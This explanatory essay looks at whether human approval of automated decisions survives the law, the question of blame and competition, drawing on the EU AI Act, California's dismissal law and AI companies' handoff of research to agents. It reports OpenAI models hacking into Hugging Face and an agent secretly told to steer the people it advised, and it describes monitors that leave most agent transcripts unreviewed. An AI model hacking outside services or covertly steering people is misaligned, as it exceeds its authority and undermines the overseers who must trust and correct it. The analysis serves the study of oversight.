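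These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment (National Law Review (2026) lists the areas), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation also added two new prohibitions to the Act (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

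Many business systems fall outside the high-risk list altogether. The retailer's dismissal software would probably be on it, but its ordering software would not.

A manager's formal approval could fail the Article 14 test if the screen gave no reasons for the proposal, or if only the head office could reverse it. Oversight can also fail when the system passes the test, for example if the manufacturer provides a clear explanation and a working stop button but the retailer gives its manager 60 proposals to review each morning. The retailer might then be breaking its own duty to assign oversight properly, although the Act doesn't set a minimum review time per proposal.

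Mozzarelli and Schneider object that the article treats the person as a monitor of the machine's output and hardly deals with how the decision is made. They also cite research in which human monitors were better at correcting a machine's small mistakes than its large ones. If this is typical, human oversight works worst in the cases where the Act requires it.

### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must tell the employee in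 writing that it relied primarily on such a system, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data.

This is the most concrete of the three rules because it lists what a reviewer might look at, including personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example similar to the warehouse dismissal, in which a reviewer reads the file, discovers the protected leave and has to discard the software's finding.

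But the wording also lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. If the personnel manager checked only the timecards, she would correctly confirm that the worker had missed 14 shifts. Her approval might then meet the corroboration requirement even though the dismissal was wrong. The retailer could still be in breach of the Act, which separately forbids using such a system to violate employment law.

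National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) expects litigation over the phrase "primarily relies", which the Act doesn't define. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the burden shifts to the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An approval logged 14 seconds after the proposal appeared would be poor evidence of a proper check.

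The penalty is $500 per violation. A real review costs $20 if it takes half an hour of a manager's time at $40 an hour. If a single $500 penalty were the only risk, a firm would save money on average by faking the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 4%. It could also face punitive damages and legal fees, but employees can't sue for these themselves. An earlier version would have let them, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The final Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

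The Act is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The Act does not stop an algorithm from rejecting a job applicant without a person's involvement.

### Who takes the blame?

All three rules assume that a person involved in the decision protects the people it affects. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how that person can become a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, although she had little control over it, and so protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the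 crash of Air France flight 447. The personnel manager could easily be another, since she didn't choose the software, leave out the medical records or decide how many cases she would get.

The usual reply is that naming an approver makes a firm more careful, because when nobody is responsible, everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. A manager who knows she will have to explain a dismissal has a reason to open the file and to refuse software that doesn't show her enough information. Naming her also gives the worker somebody to ask about the decision.

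A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 partly supports Elish's side. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, was partly to blame, but she was the only one who faced a criminal penalty. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, even though it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had put one person alone in the car to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene.

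British banking supports the reply better. Regulators there hold named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not ensured that TSB got enough assurance from its supplier that the system was ready. Unlike the safety driver and the personnel manager, he had the authority to demand more evidence or argue for a delay.

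Neither case involved a manager approving an algorithm's business proposal. Court records probably also understate how often people are blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over. The regulator fined Knight, not the technician who missed a server, but a firm can dismiss an employee or pass her over for promotion without the matter reaching a court.

The two arguments are compatible if the firm names the right person as answerable. The threat of blame can lead someone who can change the software, the data or the workload to make the system safer, but it may just lead someone who can only click to follow the machine more often, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame. In the retailer's case, it would be better to name whoever decided that one manager could review 60 dismissals in a morning. If the firm insists on naming the personnel manager, it should at least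 let her send the whole batch back.

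## Does competition push firms to drop human approval?

Competition gives a firm a reason to drop human approval when waiting for a person loses it business or delays later work. This is true of fewer decisions than people usually argue. AI companies probably face the most pressure. AI agents do most of their coding and nearly all the routine monitoring of that work, but people still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model.

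### The bottleneck argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Machines do more and more of a firm's work, faster and more cheaply than people.
2. The steps that people still do then take up most of the remaining time.
3. A firm that removes those steps gains an advantage.
4. Its rivals do the same or lose business to it.

Suppose a process takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to approve the result. Dropping approval would save a tenth of the time. If software cuts the other nine hours to one, approval takes up half of the two hours that remain.

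| Machine work | Approval | Total time | Speed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times as fast |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times as fast |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 66 minutes | 11 times as fast |

Computer engineers know this pattern as *Amdahl's law*:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

Here h is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. With h at 10% and s at 9, the process becomes five times as fast. It can't become more than ten times as fast while the hour of approval remains, however good the machines get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has already run into this limit, with human review becoming a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code with AI.

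The third step is the weak point. Dropping approval saves exactly one hour in every row of the table, and that hour may be worth very little. The olive oil supplier takes two weeks to deliver, so waiting an hour for the purchasing manager adds about 0.3% to the delivery time, and no rival will take the supermarket's customers by ordering an hour sooner.

An hour spent on approval matters much more when each round of work builds on the last. Suppose two firms each improve a product by 0.1% per round, and each round takes an hour of machine time. One firm also spends an hour approving each result. If both work around the clock for 30 days, the firm that approves results completes 360 rounds and improves its product by 43%. The other completes 720 rounds and improves its product by 105%, and the gap keeps growing.

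Even then, a firm can get most of the benefit without removing people. If it sends only a tenth of cases for approval, the average time in the second row falls from 2 hours to 1.1, which is 90% of the possible saving. Competition therefore pushes firms more strongly towards management by exception than towards no approval at all. But if the machine work later shrinks to six minutes, approving the exceptions will again account for half of the average time, and the firm will have to choose whether to keep human approval for those cases too.

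In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy BCG go further and ask readers to picture an insurer with no employees, run entirely by AI, that charges 50% less than its competitors. Removing staff is unlikely to save that much. An insurer that pays out 70% of its premiums in claims could cut premiums by only 30%, even if it eliminated every other cost. Lukic and colleagues acknowledge that no AI-only firm like this exists yet, and they expect human founders to set the mission and sign the documents for the foreseeable future. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives worry about such rivals.

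### From firms to whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the much wider claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but they also have influence simply because the institutions can't work without them. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and workers spend much of that money, so firms do well by making what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

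The same dependence exists inside a firm. A retailer that wants to cheat its suppliers needs buyers and accountants who will go along with it, and any of them may refuse or report it. If software does their jobs, the retailer needs only the few people who set the software's goals.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI. They also say the shift could speed itself up, because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in human skill at it. Reviewers would then get worse at spotting bad proposals, giving firms another reason to drop human review. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, and people might even get richer while losing their say over what the economy produces.

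The conclusion assumes that machines will outcompete people in almost every role, which is a much stronger claim than that they can reorder stock. Institutions can also serve people they don't need. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work but receive a lot of public money. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that the state still relies on human officials and taxpayers, who expect to grow old themselves. That reply is reasonable, but it shows that votes and family ties can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while other people's work is still necessary.

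If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a law that only required a person's signature would achieve little. A firm doesn't depend on an approver who accepts everything, since anyone could do her job. She would have influence only if the firm needed her judgement or she could refuse without losing her position.

### AI companies as the most advanced case

AI research resembles the example of the two firms, because a better model helps to build the next one. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that some AI companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use *handoff* to mean delegating AI research and development to AI agents until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises it. They examine three parts of handoff separately: doing the work,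 reviewing it and making decisions.

Firms have gone furthest in handing the work itself to AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, compared with more than 80% in May and a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure quantity, and an agent may write 500 lines of code where a person would have written 50.

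Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Pistillo and colleagues add that the person corrects Claude's course and approves its output. The 26% can therefore include work that people corrected, so it is not an automation rate. Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work in any area it measured.

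Software now does most of the reviewing of agents for dangerous behaviour. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. One program checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another checked transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. It flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people reviewed at most one in a million.

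This tiny share covers only dedicated safety review. People may still look at the rest for other reasons, as when an engineer reads the code she asked Claude to write. But a company can't simply hire enough safety reviewers, because spending five minutes on each of just 1% of 50 million transcripts would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

Companies have handed less decision-making to AI agents than other kinds of work. In the main text of the Apollo report, Pistillo and colleagues write that people still set the general direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The report's summary suggests that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, but the main text doesn't support this. Pistillo and colleagues expect people's role to change soon and cite company timelines of 2027 to 2028. OpenAI's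 timeline, though, is for building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company could build such a system and still require a person to approve what it does.

### Would these companies gain by removing people?

One figure in the Apollo report seems to support the bottleneck argument, but only in part. Anthropic has found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they would finish up to five times as fast without any waiting. Removing approvals would save only part of that time, because a session may be waiting for a new instruction rather than an approval, and its user may be asleep or busy with another session.

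METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant.

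Employees, by contrast, estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If speeding up some tasks 12-fold only doubled the company's pace, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45% of the original work had not sped up. This calculation is very rough, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence and the two figures use different baselines. The slow part may also have nothing to do with approval. Training a model takes weeks of computing time, so a company that stopped reviewing proposed experiments might only have more of them waiting for the same chips.

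AI agents would also have to make good decisions, not just fast ones. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the company would benefit from letting the model decide only if the company could tell when a researcher was about to go wrong. Similarly, managers who override an algorithm need to be able to tell when the algorithm is about to go wrong.

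Keeping the decision with a person may also change less than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly told to favour one option, and the people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. To know how much the agent influenced them, we would also need to know how often they would have chosen it anyway.

### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from the AI companies, which decide what to measure and publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Investors might like to hear that its product builds its own successor, but the company also has reason to reassure regulators that people remain in charge. These motives conflict, so it is hard to guess which way the figures are biased.

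METR's assessment is better evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the data that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The reason is sensible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. Staff surveys call for special caution, since METR (2026) had already criticised one in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because it was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

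Pistillo and colleagues argue that a US government centre should set a standard for how AI companies report on handoff. This gives them a reason to stress how fast handoff is happening, although they are open about how incomplete the public information is.

### Why other firms may keep approval

AI companies' experience may also not apply to other firms, because their product is software, their staff know the tools especially well, and a test can often show within minutes whether code works. Few other businesses have rolled out AI agents widely in any one function.

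In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to technologies such as electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit much. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They also think firms will want to keep control, because poorly supervised AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

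The first part of this reply is only about timing, since a firm that takes 20 years to drop approval still drops it. The second part does dispute the bottleneck argument, but it gets weaker as AI improves, because review is less often worth its cost when mistakes are rare.

Private information may outlast other reasons for keeping human approval. A better model still can't account for a rival shop closing on Friday if that fact isn't in its data. Firms could connect their software to more sources, but somebody has to notice that a fact matters before entering it. But that person doesn't have to approve every order.

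The law can remove the competitive disadvantage of human approval. If every employer in California must have a person check certain dismissals, none is at a disadvantage to a local rival for doing so. Liability affects firms less evenly. A large retailer with more to lose in court may keep a human check that a small competitor skips, and the competitor may be cheaper until something goes wrong.

Lukic and colleagues suggest that customers might doubt whether a new insurer run entirely by AI would pay their claims, and that an established company could make it more credible by guaranteeing its promises. This is mostly conjecture, and it concerns who guarantees the product. Customers who are paid quickly and fairly may not mind that no person approved the payment.

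Insurers could make human approval profitable even if the reviewer never catches anything. Suppose it costs a firm $30,000 a year to have a person approve every payment above $50,000. If its insurer then charges $40,000 less for fraud cover, the firm saves $10,000 overall. But the insurer's aim is to reduce claims, so if it found from its records that automatic payment limits worked better, it would give the discount for those instead.

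### Pauses after incidents

In 2026 AI companies sometimes slowed down after their agents caused trouble. OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). It also began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour (The Indian Express, *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*). Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which decisions.

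These cases count against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which competition prevents a company from slowing down at all. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work while its rivals were free to continue. But a pause after an accident is very different from routine approval. To judge whether the pause strengthened human control, we would need to know what changed when training resumed. If the company only added better monitoring software, people may have no more say over individual actions than before.

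Another incident at OpenAI shows how slow intervention can be even when people are watching. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitoring program flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after another two and a half hours. They also worry that many alarms could go off at once. At about 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years to get through 5,000. The reviewers could surely work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

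The companies' statements about slowing down fit the competition argument better. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is for the following month. A month is too short to show that the call had failed, but if progress were still accelerating a year later, that would be strong evidence that companies can't slow down alone.

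### What to watch for

A firm may drop human approval because competitors force it to, or because its software has become better than its reviewers. Only the first reason supports the argument that competition pushes firms to drop approval. Some observations would help distinguish the two reasons, and others would show whether firms are keeping human approval.

| What to observe | Favours the bottleneck argument | Favours lasting approval |
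|---|---|---|
| Firms that drop approval | They take customers from slower rivals | Costly mistakes lead them to bring it back |
| Decisions reserved for people | The list shrinks soon after a rival shortens its own | The list stays much the same as AI improves |
| After an incident | People regain no lasting say over what agents do | New approvals remain after public attention fades |
| Insurance | Premiums are the same with or without a reviewer | Insurers charge clearly less when people approve large payments |

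None of these would show whether the remaining approvers exercise any judgement. To find out, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies test the people who make the reserved decisions by planting bad proposals, and disclose how many they reject. A retailer could test its buyers the same way. Airport security in the United States already tests screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to their X-ray displays.

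The most direct test would compare firms that use the same software but face different amounts of competition. A water company with a local monopoly and a parcel company with five rivals might both use the same AI agents to schedule vehicle repairs. If both stopped having people approve the schedules at about the same time, the likely reason would be that the software had become good enough. If the parcel company stopped years earlier, and had more vehicles off the road as a result, competition would be a much better explanation.
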